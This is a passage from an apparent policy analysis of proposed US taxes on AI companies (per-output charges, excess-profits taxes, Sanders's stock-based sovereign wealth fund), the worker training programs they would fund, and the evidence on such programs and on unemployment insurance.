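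The gasoline tax has the opposite problem. Its rate hasn't changed since 1993, so inflation reduces its real value every year. Congress could write a formula into Kelly's bill that adjusts the charge to AI prices, or let the Treasury reset it annually. Without either, the charge might go unchanged for decades, as the gasoline tax has.

A percentage tax like Casar's avoids the problem because it falls along with the price. Supporters of a fixed charge could call this a weakness. If the price of AI fell by 90 percent and companies used the same amount of it to replace the same number of people, a percentage tax would raise 90 percent less while the workers needed just as much help. That is a fair point, although cheaper AI would probably lead companies to use much more of it, so revenue would fall by less.

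### Foreign and self-hosted models

Customers could also avoid the tax by switching suppliers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers or on ones rented from a smaller company. Kelly's tax would fall only on the largest technology companies, so a small American firm that ran a Chinese open-weight model would presumably owe nothing, and its customers might get much the same memo untaxed.

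The number of customers who would switch depends on the size of the tax. Running a model privately takes expensive chips and people who know how to use them, so few businesses would do it to save 2 percent. Many more would consider it if the tax doubled the price. Customers who generate images and video seem especially likely to switch, because a charge on data would be very large compared with what images and video cost to make.

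Congress could tax foreign companies on their sales to American customers, as the European Union does by collecting value-added tax from foreign sellers of digital services. Self-hosting is harder to tax because no sale takes place. Casar's bill would charge a company that deploys an open-weight model to reduce workforce costs. This would at least cover a large employer that replaced its call center with a downloaded model. But the employer could say that it adopted the model to improve service and that the staff left for other reasons. A new company that used AI from the start would have no former employees to count.

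### Taxing what businesses buy

A more basic objection from economists is that some taxes on AI use can make the economy less efficient, even if the government could measure that use perfectly. In *The Future of Tax Policy* (2026), published by the Brookings Institution, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood distinguish AI services that people buy for themselves from those that businesses use to make something else. A tax on business use can have this effect because it changes how businesses produce things, while a tax on personal use works like an ordinary sales tax. A critic's article, *Why Brookings Gets AI Taxation Wrong* (2026), quotes them as comparing taxes on computing to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution."

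The reasoning goes back to Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed in 1971 that a government with enough other taxes available should generally not tax what businesses buy from each other. Suppose a firm can do a task with AI for $95 or with a person for $100. A $10 tax on the AI makes the person cheaper, so the firm hires the person. The task now uses $5 more in resources, and the government collects nothing from the tax. A firm that keeps using AI may pass the tax on to its customers. If those customers are businesses that also buy taxed AI, the tax builds up at each stage. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian research group, similarly argues in *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* that such a tax would discourage companies from using AI to make the products everyone buys.

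Korinek and Lockwood's distinction implies exempting businesses, much as a value-added tax system refunds the tax they pay on purchases. Politicians have mostly proposed the opposite. A spokesperson for Steyer told Bloomberg Tax that his tax would apply to large-scale corporate use and not to consumers. Voters may not want to pay tax on help with a child's homework, and business use is what threatens jobs. Exempting businesses would be more efficient by the economists' standard, but people using AI to plan holidays would pay the tax while a company that automated its accounts department would not.

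Casar's office argues that existing law favors machines. An employer pays 7.65 percent of most wages in payroll tax, or $3,825 a year for a worker earning $50,000, and stops paying it when software takes over the job. A tax on AI would partly offset this advantage. The tax system is already distorted, which weakens the efficiency argument. But the payroll tax is a percentage of what the worker costs, so its natural match is a percentage of what the AI costs, as in Casar's tax, rather than a charge per 10 kilobytes.

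Some economists also want automation to slow down. Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, has called a compute tax a "sensible policy lever" for that purpose. The economist Brian Albrecht, who quotes him in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, agrees that the tax would slow automation but thinks it is about as bad as a tax can be. Their disagreement is partly about whether AI should spread more slowly, which a better unit of measurement wouldn't settle.

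### Checking the count

A tax on AI use requires a count that the government can verify. An agency could first buy AI services as an ordinary customer and check whether the company's records match what it received. It could then compare each company's figures with industry norms and charge a standard amount to any company whose figures looked too low. If doubts remained, inspectors could examine the company's servers and records.

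Buying the service is a good way to check final outputs, because the customer has the file and can measure it, but a poor way to check reasoning that customers can't see. A tax on final outputs alone would therefore be the easiest to check, though it would miss most of the work in a long reasoning run.

Billing records can help with this, because a developer that charges customers for 50,000 tokens of reasoning would have trouble telling the tax agency that its model wrote 5,000. Companies don't bill for kilobytes of AI output, so they would have to keep a separate count for Kelly's tax, which takes away some of the advantage of using bytes. Subscriptions weaken both approaches, because a customer who pays $20 a month usually gets no count of tokens or bytes.

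The government could instead count the arithmetic operations that AI chips perform. This would track computing effort much better than data does, but the count would be nearly impossible to check without access to the data center. Electricity is easier to meter. Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for taxing AI companies partly on the energy their data centers use. Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026) would also pay for worker transitions by charging for AI infrastructure, and it expressly rejects taxing AI use directly. Electricity readings are harder to manipulate than counts of generated data, but they also include the power a data center uses to train new models or host ordinary websites.

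## What would count as an AI company's excess profits?

The excess profits tax would apply only to the part of an AI firm's profit above whatever level the law treats as normal. No figures are available for the rate or the normal level, and published accounts of the bill don't define an AI firm. Senator Mark Kelly's announcement refers to "companies benefiting the most from" AI, which could include a chipmaker such as Nvidia, or even a bank that cut its costs with chatbots.

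Two of the bill's supporters give different descriptions of which companies should pay. In the endorsements published by Senator Mark Kelly, the Reverend Al Sharpton says the obligation lies with companies "profiting from artificial intelligence," while Jon Shirley, a former president of Microsoft, says companies "ushering in AI" should pay. A tax on excess profits would reach the companies Sharpton describes but miss some that Shirley describes, such as OpenAI, which is ushering in AI but loses money.

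### Two ways to set normal profit

However Congress defines these terms, the calculation has the same form:

tax = rate × max(0, profit − normal profit)

The "max" keeps the tax from going below zero, so a firm that earns a normal profit or less owes nothing.

Congress could define normal profit as a set return on capital, meaning a fixed percentage of the money invested in the business. It could also use the firm's average profit in earlier years. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a firm earns $100 billion on $400 billion of capital, that it averaged $70 billion in earlier years and that the tax rate is 50 percent:

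| | 10 percent return on capital | Average of earlier years |
|---|---|---|
| Normal profit | $40 billion | $70 billion |
| Excess profit | $60 billion | $30 billion |
| Tax at 50 percent | $30 billion | $15 billion |

Using a company's earlier profits as the baseline is simpler, because nobody has to value its capital. But this method counts huge profits as normal if the company was already making them, and it works badly for a new company, which may have no earlier profits. If the baseline is the average of the previous four years, it also rises with the company's profits. When annual profit jumps from $20 billion to $100 billion and stays there, the excess is $80 billion in the first year, then $60 billion, $40 billion, $20 billion and nothing. Fixing the base years permanently avoids this, but the comparison becomes less meaningful as time passes.

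The two methods would also treat the largest technology companies quite differently. The next table uses the profits they reported to shareholders for 2025, or for the fiscal years ending in June 2025 for Microsoft and January 2026 for Nvidia. For one method, the table assumes a normal return of 10 percent on shareholders' equity at the start of the year, and for the other, it uses a base period of roughly 2019 to 2022, before most of the AI boom.

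| Company | Profit | Excess over a 10 percent return | Excess over the earlier average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $132 billion | $100 billion | $80 billion |
| Nvidia | $120 billion | $112 billion | $115 billion |
| Microsoft | $102 billion | $75 billion | $47 billion |
| Amazon | $78 billion | $49 billion | $62 billion |
| Meta | $60 billion | $42 billion | $33 billion |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI | Losses | None | None |

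Microsoft would have a much smaller excess under the earlier average, because it was very profitable before the boom. Amazon would have a smaller excess under the return on capital, because it has invested heavily in warehouses and data centers and made less money in the base years. Nvidia would have an enormous excess under either method. These figures cover whole companies, including profits that have little to do with AI.

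The three developers in the last row would owe nothing for now because they were still unprofitable in October 2026. OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion, according to news reports. Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI, whose losses reduced Microsoft's profit by $3.1 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2025.

### Why economists like the idea

Economists generally expect a tax on true excess profit to do little damage, because investments that were worth making without the tax are still worth making with it. Suppose investors will pay for a $1 billion data center only if it earns them at least $100 million a year. If it makes a $100 million profit, a 21 percent tax on all of that profit leaves them with $79 million, so they don't build it. An excess profits tax that exempts a 10 percent return takes nothing, so they build it. If the data center earns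 $160 million, a 50 percent tax on the excess takes $30 million and leaves $130 million, still more than they needed.

The tax should also have little effect on prices, because the price that earns the most profit before the tax would still earn the most after it. The company's owners would therefore bear most of the tax, at least until they found ways to report less profit.

The ordinary corporate income tax has already moved partway toward this model. Since 2025, companies have been able to deduct the full cost of most equipment, including AI chips, in the year they buy it. The government in effect pays 21 percent of the cost and later takes 21 percent of the income, so an investment that earns only a normal return bears roughly no tax. In the meantime, the Treasury collects much less. *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives* (Faler 2026) reports that corporate tax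 payments are falling sharply while profits soar, and that AI spending is a big reason. Ramzanali reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025.

These deductions could also greatly reduce what an excess profits tax collects. Suppose a company earns $100 billion before the cost of $80 billion of new chips. In its accounts for shareholders, it spreads that cost over five years and reports a profit of $84 billion. On its tax return, it deducts the full cost at once and reports $20 billion. If normal profit is $40 billion, the company has an excess of $44 billion in its shareholder accounts and none on its tax return. A tax based on ordinary taxable income could therefore miss the companies that are building the most, at least while they keep building.

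### Why it is harder in practice

AI profits are hard to separate from other profits at a company such as Alphabet. Google shows AI-written answers above its search results and sells ads on the same page, and its AI researchers use the same data centers as its cloud customers. If the tax covered only an AI division, the company could reduce that division's profit by charging it more for computing. A tax on the whole company would also fall on profits from older businesses.

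Investments in other AI companies complicate this further. Amazon's profit in the third quarter of 2025 included a $9.5 billion pre-tax gain on its stake in Anthropic, which was losing money. Congress would have to decide whether a gain on shares Amazon hadn't sold counts as AI profit.

Capital is hard to measure because much of what an AI developer owns is knowledge. Accounting rules generally treat research salaries and the cost of training models as expenses, so this spending doesn't add to the capital on a company's books. For example, a developer might have spent $50 billion on research and training and own $10 billion of equipment. A 10 percent return would be $1 billion on the equipment alone, or $6 billion on the full $60 billion. If the developer earns $6 billion, its excess profit is zero if the law counts research and training as capital, and $5 billion if it doesn't. But counting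 all past research would be too generous to the developer, because a model from three years ago may be worth almost nothing.

Excess profit is also the easiest kind of profit to move abroad. A company can't easily move a data center out of Virginia, but it can transfer the rights to its software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and pay that subsidiary royalties. With a 50 percent tax on top of the ordinary one, the company would save an additional $500 million for every $1 billion of excess profit it moved beyond the tax's reach. The law would need strict rules on what the American business could pay its subsidiaries.

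The last difficulty is risk, and it probably matters most for AI. Suppose investors put $1 billion into each of ten start-ups. Nine fail, and the tenth returns $15 billion. The investors have made $5 billion overall, but the tenth company looks far more profitable on its own. After a 10 percent normal return, its excess profit is $13.9 billion, and a 50 percent tax takes $6.95 billion. The investors are left with about $8 billion from the $10 billion they put in, so they would have done better not to invest.

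The government could fix this by also paying half of each failed company's shortfall. The investors would then keep about $13 billion, and the investment would still be worth making. But governments rarely compensate failed technology companies. They usually let a company subtract past losses from later profits, which helps only companies that survive. This would also delay the revenue, since a developer that had lost $40 billion and then earned $10 billion of excess profit a year would owe nothing for the first four profitable years.

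### Wartime taxes and the oil windfall tax

The United States has taxed excess profits in three wars. In October 1917 Congress exempted a return of 7 to 9 percent on capital and taxed the profit above the exemption at rates from 20 to 60 percent. It expected roughly $1 billion from the tax's first year, and corporations owed about $1.6 billion. But companies and the Treasury fought over how much capital each business had. By 1919 Treasury Secretary Carter Glass was complaining that the tax encouraged companies to be wasteful and to overstate their capital. Congress ended the tax after 1921.

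In the Second World War, Congress let companies choose between the two methods. They could exempt either 95 percent of their average profit from 1936 to 1939 or a return of up to 8 percent on capital. The tax rate on profits above the exemption reached 95 percent in 1944, although the law capped a company's total tax and promised a partial refund after the war. The tax raised about $11 billion in fiscal year 1945, roughly a quarter of federal revenue. Congress ended the tax when the war ended, then brought back a milder version for the Korean War and let it expire at the end of 1953.

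These taxes show that an excess profits tax can raise a great deal of money, but wartime conditions were unusually favorable. Much of the excess came from government orders, there was an obvious peacetime period for comparison, and companies could expect the tax to end. AI profits have no such end date, so a company deciding whether to build a data center in 2027 has to consider how much tax it might owe in 2035.

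The crude oil windfall profit tax of 1980 is a less encouraging example. Congress passed it as the government was lifting price controls on American oil, which would let producers charge the much higher world price. Despite its name, it was an excise tax on each barrel. The law set a base price for each category of oil and taxed the difference between that price and the selling price at up to 70 percent. If an oil company sold a barrel from an old well for $33 and the base price was $13, the tax was about $14. The government therefore didn't have to measure companies' capital.

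The tax raised far less than expected because forecasters had assumed that oil prices would keep rising. The price of a barrel fell from about $35 in 1981 to less than $15 in 1986, and the windfall disappeared. The Congressional Research Service later put the tax's gross revenue at about $80 billion, against a forecast of $393 billion for 1980 to 1990. It also found that the tax had reduced domestic oil production somewhat and increased imports. Congress repealed the tax in 1988.

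A forecast for Kelly's tax would similarly depend on AI profits, which are arguably harder to predict than the price of oil was in 1980. Some of the companies that might pay the tax have never had a profitable year.

### Sanders's tax on stock

Sanders's bill avoids measuring profit by taxing stock instead. He introduced it on 18 June as S. 4825, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Thomson Reuters' *Sanders Calls for Tax on Systemically Important AI Activity Payable in Equity* reports that he described stock as "something that is far more valuable" than profits.

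The $200 million threshold in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* counts annual receipts from AI data centers, computing infrastructure, AI services and advanced robotics, according to a summary of the bill. That definition would cover Nvidia and the cloud companies as well as AI developers. A company such as Alphabet would have 90 days to separate its AI business from everything else, and the government would take half of the AI business. That is very little time to divide up shared data centers and staff. The bill also has rules to stop companies from moving offshore to escape the tax.

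A company can pay in stock even if it has no cash. *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, from the LPE Project, a network of legal scholars, describes the payment as newly issued shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government, and its existing owners would hold half the company. *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason, calls the use of gross receipts "savvy" because most AI companies have no profits yet.

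The threshold would make it harder for start-ups to raise money. A start-up with $199 million in AI receipts would owe nothing, but at $200 million it would owe half of the company. Investors would take that into account years before a start-up reached the threshold.

The summary estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay out 5 percent a year, which is $350 billion, or more than $1,000 per person. But Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its stock, and that Sanders said the money would come from shareholder dividends. Alphabet, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta together made about $490 billion in profit in the years shown above. Even if they had paid out all of it, including profit from businesses outside AI, the fund's half would have been $245 billion, well short of $350 billion. They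 pay out only a small part of their profits as dividends, and Amazon pays none. The LPE Project suggests that the public could regularly sell some of its shares, which would solve the problem, but the bill as Roll Call describes it doesn't allow this.

If the companies' value fell, the government would bear half the loss because it would own half of each company, though it would have paid nothing for its shares. The summary is only partly right that the companies would bear the losses. Owning the shares would also give the government a financial reason to protect the companies. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may themselves want public stakes as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their trouble making a profit. Sanders's bill would ban using the fund for bailouts, but the government could still regulate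 its own investments lightly.

### What each would collect

The Tax Foundation, a research group that usually favors lower taxes, points out that AI could have a wide range of economic outcomes. Kelly's excess profits tax and Sanders's stock tax would perform very differently across that range. Take an imaginary developer with $100 billion of capital and a market value of $500 billion when both taxes begin. Assume a normal return of 10 percent, an excess profits tax rate of 50 percent and a company that pays half of any profit as dividends, and ignore other taxes:

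| What happens to the company | Annual profit | Excess profits tax per year | Dividends to Sanders's fund per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays unprofitable | Loss of $5 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| It grows slowly | $12 billion | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| It becomes very profitable | $110 billion | $50 billion | $27.5 billion |

If the company stays unprofitable, Sanders's fund could lose the entire $250 billion its stock was worth on paper at the start, because it can't sell the shares. Kelly's bill would collect no excess profits tax from the company, but his taxes on advertising and AI use could still raise money. If the company sold no ads, the advertising tax would have to come from other companies.

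With slow growth, the public gets more from Sanders's fund, because a shareholder receives part of the normal profit as well as the excess. When profits are large, the excess profits tax can raise more cash. In the last row it brings in nearly twice as much as the dividends, although the fund would also own half of a far more valuable company.

Congress could change the rate of Kelly's tax, or its definition of normal profit, as it learned which of these outcomes was happening. Reversing Sanders's tax would be much harder. By the time a later Congress decided that half was too much, many of the original shareholders would have sold their shares, and returning the government's stock would give a windfall to whoever had bought them.

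## Which jobs and training programs would the fund pay for, and who would decide?

The bill would create grants for "paid service-to-career pathways" into jobs that depend on human judgment, trust and physical presence, according to Roll Call. The supporters whose endorsements Senator Mark Kelly published mention other programs too. Taken together, these accounts give the following picture of everything except the higher unemployment benefits:

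| Program | Who it would help | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Service-to-career grants | Jobseekers | Paid posts that lead into careers; one supporter says the work would carry a credential |
| National service | Entry-level workers "being squeezed out by AI" | A major expansion of national service jobs, possibly through the same grants |
| Apprenticeships and training | Apprentices, new and existing workers, people in mid-career | Workforce training and postsecondary education |
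| AI literacy | Not specified | Not specified |
| Business support | Entrepreneurs and small businesses | Programs to help people start and run businesses |
| Community support | Communities, including tribal workforces | Not specified |

None of these accounts gives a dollar amount or share of the fund for any program, or explains who could apply. The bill's stated purpose, which includes expanding "economic security, quality jobs, and community benefits," is broad enough to cover almost any local project. Help for communities is especially vague. O'Sullivan reported that the money would also go toward power and water infrastructure, but that detail is probably left over from the 2025 roadmap.

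Federal job programs usually pay organizations, which then hire or train people. Rep. Casar's tax bill, for example, would give grants to states, cities, tribes, localities, nonprofits, unions and educational institutions. Kelly's fund may well pay a similar list of organizations. Congress would also have to choose between formula grants, which give every state a share based on something like its unemployment rate, and competitive grants, which go to the best applications. Competitive grants make it easier to turn down a weak program, but they may not reach every state.

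### What a service-to-career job might look like

Suppose a hospital receives a grant and hires a former call center worker for a year at $20 an hour. The grant covers her wages of about $40,000 and a nursing assistant course. She finishes the year with a certificate and a year's experience, and the hospital or a competitor then hires her at its own expense. The figures are assumed, but the bill's description suggests an arrangement like this.

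How much she gains depends on the career she enters, because pay varies widely among jobs that need human presence. In May 2024, median annual pay was about $94,000 for registered nurses, $62,000 for electricians, $35,000 for home health and personal care aides, and $32,000 for child care workers. The median customer service representative earned about $43,000, so one who became a home care aide would typically take a pay cut of about $8,000.

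There are far more openings for aides than for nurses. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of home health and personal care aides to grow by about 740,000 between 2024 and 2034, the largest increase of any occupation. A program that counted only job placements would have a strong incentive to train aides. If Congress wants the program to lead to better-paid work, it could require grant recipients to report what participants earn a year or two later.

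### Who would qualify

The bill's supporters talk about workers displaced by AI, but it can be very hard to tell whether AI caused a particular layoff. In a single year, a company might buy a chatbot, move some calls overseas, lose customers and then close a call center. New York added a question about automation to its layoff notices in March 2025. In roughly the first year, none of the companies that filed notices said technology was the reason.

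Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the main federal program for workers who lost jobs to imports, required proof of what caused the layoffs. Workers, their union or their employer had to petition the Department of Labor, and an investigator decided whether trade had contributed. As a result, two people who lost similar jobs in the same town could get very different help. TAA stopped accepting new petitions in July 2022, when Congress let its authorization lapse.

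Kelly's fund might avoid this problem by helping jobseekers whatever the reason they lost their jobs. He describes it as being for "workers, jobseekers, and communities as the economy changes," which doesn't suggest a test of what caused a job loss. But this approach would cost more, because far more people would qualify.

### The council

A council of AI experts would oversee the fund, but Roll Call doesn't say who would appoint its members or whether they would choose grants or only give advice. Stephen Roe Lewis, governor of the Gila River Indian Community in Arizona, says in his endorsement that the bill provides for "consistent monitoring of AI advancements." The council might do this monitoring, but Lewis doesn't say who would.

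The council's powers would affect who could appoint it. The Supreme Court held in 1976, in *Buckley v. Valeo*, that Congress can't appoint people who exercise significant authority under federal law. The president, or perhaps the secretary of labor, would therefore have to appoint the members of a council that awarded grants. Congressional leaders could appoint a council that only gave advice, but an agency would then make the decisions and could ignore that advice.

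Congress got around this for medical research by using PCORI, a nonprofit institute that pays for studies comparing medical treatments. The institute gets money from a federal trust fund partly funded by a fee on health plans. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, appoints most of the institute's board. The law reserves seats for patients, doctors, insurers and others, and the board approves the research. Kelly could copy this arrangement, although giving a private institute control of a national jobs program would be a much bigger step.

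Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* would set up a different body, a National Workforce Transition Board, to support training and education for workers as employers adopt AI and other new technology.

Both would have to fit in with the local workforce boards that already direct much of federal spending on job training. By law, most members of a local board must come from business, and at least a fifth must represent workers. Roll Call's description of Kelly's council mentions labor, higher education and workforce development but not employers, though the list may be incomplete. Leaving employers out would be a serious gap, because the training programs with the best results have worked closely with the companies that hire their graduates.

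Conflicts of interest are another problem. Unions run apprenticeships, universities teach courses and workforce agencies place people in jobs, so the groups on the council are also likely to apply for its money. Ethics rules would probably stop a member from voting on a grant to her own college, but they would do less to stop her from favoring colleges over other kinds of training.

### Training that has raised earnings

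Many of the recent bills on AI and jobs would create training programs, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (October 2026). Since the 1970s, researchers have studied how well such programs work. The most reliable evidence comes from randomized trials, in which a lottery decides which applicants get a place, so that those who get in and those who don't are alike on average at the start. If the winners later earn more, the program is very probably the reason.

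The best results come from sector-based programs, which train people for particular jobs in an industry that is hiring. They usually add career advice and help with finding a job. Three trials stand out:

| Program | People in the trial | What it offered | Effect on earnings | Approximate cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance | 2,564 low-income adults in New York City, Tulsa and northeast Ohio | Training for a chosen industry, job placement, and coaching after people started work | About $1,900, or 14 percent, in the second year | $5,200 to $6,700 |
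| Project QUEST | 410 adults in San Antonio | Community college courses for health care jobs, with counseling and financial help | About $5,000 a year by the sixth year | $10,500 |
| Year Up | 2,544 people aged 18 to 24 in eight areas | Six months of training and a six-month internship | About $7,000 a year or more, lasting for several years | $28,000 |

The average for WorkAdvance combines very different results from its four providers. Per Scholas, which trained people in the Bronx for computer support jobs, raised their earnings in the second year by about 26 percent. St. Nicks Alliance in Brooklyn, which focused on cleaning up environmental hazards, didn't raise earnings. Per Scholas had years of experience in its industry and knew what employers there wanted. A council deciding between two applications would probably learn more from each organization's record than from its description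 of the course.

The economist Lawrence Katz and colleagues found that participants in these programs earned more mainly because they moved into better-paid jobs and industries, rather than because more of them had a job. This supports the idea behind the service-to-career grants, as long as the careers pay well. Project QUEST is the most encouraging precedent, since many of its participants became nurses, and nursing depends heavily on judgment and physical presence. Year Up is the closest match in form, because it combines training with a long work placement.

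Both comparisons are limited because the programs chose their participants carefully. WorkAdvance providers accepted only about one applicant in five, after testing basic skills and checking that people could commit to the training. The lottery took place after this screening, so the results don't apply to the applicants who were screened out. A national program open to every displaced worker would have to either turn most of them away or accept people without evidence that this kind of training works for them.

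Also, the trials began between 2006 and 2014, before chatbots could do office work. Per Scholas trained people to fix computers and answer technical questions, and Year Up placed many of its interns in information technology and finance. AI is now good at some of this work, so past success in placing people in computer support jobs is weaker evidence for a program that would start in 2027 than for one that started ten years ago.

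### What happened when the government did it nationally

The largest test of ordinary federal training was much less encouraging. Researchers led by the firm Mathematica picked 28 local areas at random and, starting in late 2011, assigned roughly 35,000 jobseekers there to three groups. The first group could use everything the federal programs for adults and dislocated workers offered, including money for training. The second could get one-on-one help from staff but no federal training money. The third could use only basic services, such as job listings and computers.

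People who could get help from staff such as career counselors earned 7 to 20 percent more over 30 months than those who got only basic services, depending on whether the earnings data came from government records or surveys. Adding training vouchers, which cost much more than counseling, made no clear difference.

This doesn't prove the training was useless. Many people without federal money found another way to pay for a course, so the groups in the trial differed less in training than one might expect. Thirty months is also fairly short when participants spend part of it studying. In the Project QUEST trial, participants earned less than the other group at first but more later.

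But it does show that paying for training isn't enough. The federal programs mostly let people choose a course from an approved list, while sector programs start with the jobs employers need to fill. If the fund's training money went to states by formula and then to individuals as vouchers, its training programs would look more like the federal ones than like WorkAdvance.

### Workers who have lost a good job

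Most people in the WorkAdvance and Project QUEST trials had low earnings before they applied, but many of the people AI displaces could come from better-paid jobs. A course that leads to a $35,000 job would raise the pay of a 25-year-old who earned $18,000, but a 50-year-old bookkeeper who earned $60,000 would still earn much less than before.

In a study of Pennsylvania workers, the economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that people who lost long-held jobs were still earning about 25 percent less than expected years later. In a later study of displaced workers in Washington State, they found that a year of community college raised long-term earnings by about 9 percent for men and 13 percent for women. If the bookkeeper's pay falls by 25 percent to $45,000, a year of college would raise it to about $49,000 for a man or $51,000 for a woman, which makes up for less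 than half of the loss.

In Washington, the gains also depended on the type of course. They came mostly from technical subjects, such as health care, science and skilled trades, and were small for other courses. This is encouraging for using the fund to train nurses and electricians, but less so for training in softer skills such as communication, which the bill also mentions.

Studies disagree about whether Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) helped workers. It was more generous than most federal programs and could give workers two years or more of training and income support. Mathematica compared TAA participants in 26 states with similar people who had claimed ordinary unemployment benefits. Four years after losing their jobs, the TAA participants were earning about $3,300 a year less. But this wasn't a randomized trial, and workers who lose jobs to imports may have worse prospects than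 their age and earlier pay suggest.

The economist Benjamin Hyman made a better comparison, using records on about 300,000 workers. Some Labor Department investigators approved more petitions than others, and chance largely determined which investigator a group of workers got, so Hyman compared workers who had lenient investigators with those who had strict ones. He found that workers who retrained gave up about $10,000 in income while they studied but had earned about $50,000 more in total after ten years. By then, their annual advantage had largely faded.

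Hyman's method accounts for hidden differences between workers, so his result deserves more weight. It suggests that long training with income support can help people who have lost a good job, but takes years to pay off. The bill's higher unemployment benefits would last 26 weeks, shorter than most health care courses at Project QUEST. Someone training to be a nurse would need another source of income for the rest of the course, perhaps a paid service post.

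### Apprenticeships, service and small businesses

Employers pay apprentices from the first day, so they have an income while they train. In his 2025 roadmap, Senator Mark Kelly pointed to union-led apprenticeships as a model. Mathematica studied registered apprenticeships in ten states in 2012 and found that, in the sixth year after enrolling, apprentices earned about $6,600 more than similar people who hadn't taken part.

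That is a large gain, but the evidence is weaker than for sector training. Employers choose their apprentices, which makes it difficult to assign places by lottery, and many apprentices leave before they finish. Those who stay may be people who would have done well anyway. The researchers tried to adjust for this, but they couldn't observe everything an employer notices in an interview. Grants also can't create an apprenticeship unless an employer wants to hire someone, and companies tend to take on fewer apprentices in a recession.

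There is less evidence that national service leads to better pay. Gene Sperling, one of the bill's supporters, says that service jobs could give entry-level workers experience, judgment and managerial skills. That is plausible, but studies of AmeriCorps, the main federal service program, have mostly looked at civic life. A study that followed members for eight years found that they were more involved in their communities than similar people who had asked about joining but didn't join. It found little sign of large effects on earnings.

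In the 1970s, the National Supported Work Demonstration tested paid work more directly. It randomly assigned about 6,600 people who had trouble finding work to either a temporary subsidized job or a comparison group. Earnings rose while the jobs lasted. Afterwards, women who had been on welfare for a long time kept a clear advantage, but young people who had left school early did not. Whether a subsidized job leads to a career seems to depend on who takes part and what comes next, so the credential and the link to a permanent employer are probably the most important parts of Kelly's proposal.

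Business support did little for long-term earnings in the best trial available. Project GATE, a federal program, offered free classes and advice to people who wanted to start a business. Researchers randomly chose which of about 4,200 applicants in Pennsylvania, Minnesota and Maine would get this help. Those who got it started businesses sooner, particularly if they had been unemployed, but five years later they were no more likely than the other applicants to own one and didn't earn more. Loans or grants might do better than classes, but it's unclear from published accounts what kind of support the bill would offer.

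AI literacy training has the least evidence behind it. There seems to be no randomized trial in which a general course on using AI raised earnings, and such a course could be out of date within a year. Short courses are cheap, so even a small benefit could justify them, but they wouldn't do much for a translator whose clients had stopped hiring translators.

### Training when jobs are scarce

Most of these studies compare people who got help with people who didn't, which can overstate a program's benefits. If a training program helps Maria get a job that would otherwise have gone to David, she earns more and he earns less. His loss is left out if he isn't in the study, and if he is in the comparison group, it makes the program look even more effective.

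In France, the economist Bruno Crépon and colleagues randomly varied the share of young, educated jobseekers offered help with their job search across 235 areas, from none to all. The help made people more likely to find a stable job, but partly at the expense of jobseekers who didn't get help, and their losses were greatest where jobs were hardest to find. If AI reduced the number of jobs across a whole region, a program that helped people compete for the remaining ones would look more successful than it was.

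The fund could also train people for the wrong jobs. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation caused by artificial intelligence*, a paper from the research group Equitable Growth, argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers now. That is convincing for income support, which is useful whatever job a person has lost, but less so for a two-year course, because somebody has to choose an occupation without knowing whether employers will still be hiring when the course ends.

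The service-to-career grants have an advantage here because they would pay for additional work instead of only preparing people to apply for existing jobs. A town with too little child care could use a grant to hire ten more child care workers without anyone else losing a job. But the jobs may be hard to fund after the grant runs out. Parents often can't afford to pay more, and most of the money for home care comes from Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Unless those budgets also grow, the town may have ten people with a credential and no permanent jobs for them.

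## How would unemployment benefits change?

The bill would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 percent of a worker's previous wage for 26 weeks, according to Roll Call. The average claimant now gets a little over 40 percent, so many people's weekly payments would nearly double. This could easily become the fund's largest expense, because unemployment benefits normally go to everyone who qualifies, while grant programs are limited by their budgets.

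### How unemployment insurance works now

Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* defines unemployment insurance as a joint federal-state program that temporarily replaces part of the wages of people who lose a job through no fault of their own. Each state sets benefits and eligibility within federal rules. People who quit without a good reason usually get nothing, and claimants have to keep looking for work.

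Employers fund unemployment insurance through state and federal payroll taxes. State taxes pay for ordinary benefits, while the federal tax mostly pays for running the system. A company's state tax rate depends partly on how many of its former workers have claimed benefits, so layoffs raise its later taxes. The state tax applies only to the first part of each worker's annual pay, which is $8,000 in Arizona. The federal tax is nominally 6 percent of the first $7,000, or $420 per worker, but employers in states that follow the federal rules get a credit that reduces it to $42.

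Most states base benefits on recent earnings, aim to replace about half of the previous wage, and cap the weekly amount. Mississippi's cap is $235, while Washington State's passed $1,100 in 2025. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks, but Florida and North Carolina stop at 12 when unemployment is low.

In 2024, according to Labor Department figures, the average payment was roughly $460 a week and the average claimant collected it for about 15 weeks. More than a third of claimants used up their benefits. Only a little over a quarter of unemployed people were receiving state benefits, because the rest had quit, run out of benefits, worked too little to qualify or never applied.

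A higher replacement rate doesn't help people who can't claim unemployment benefits. They normally include freelancers, such as a translator who loses her clients to AI, and graduates who have never had a job. *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* (Monroe, 2026) considers workers in this position and recommends investing in economic resilience before AI disrupts the labor market.

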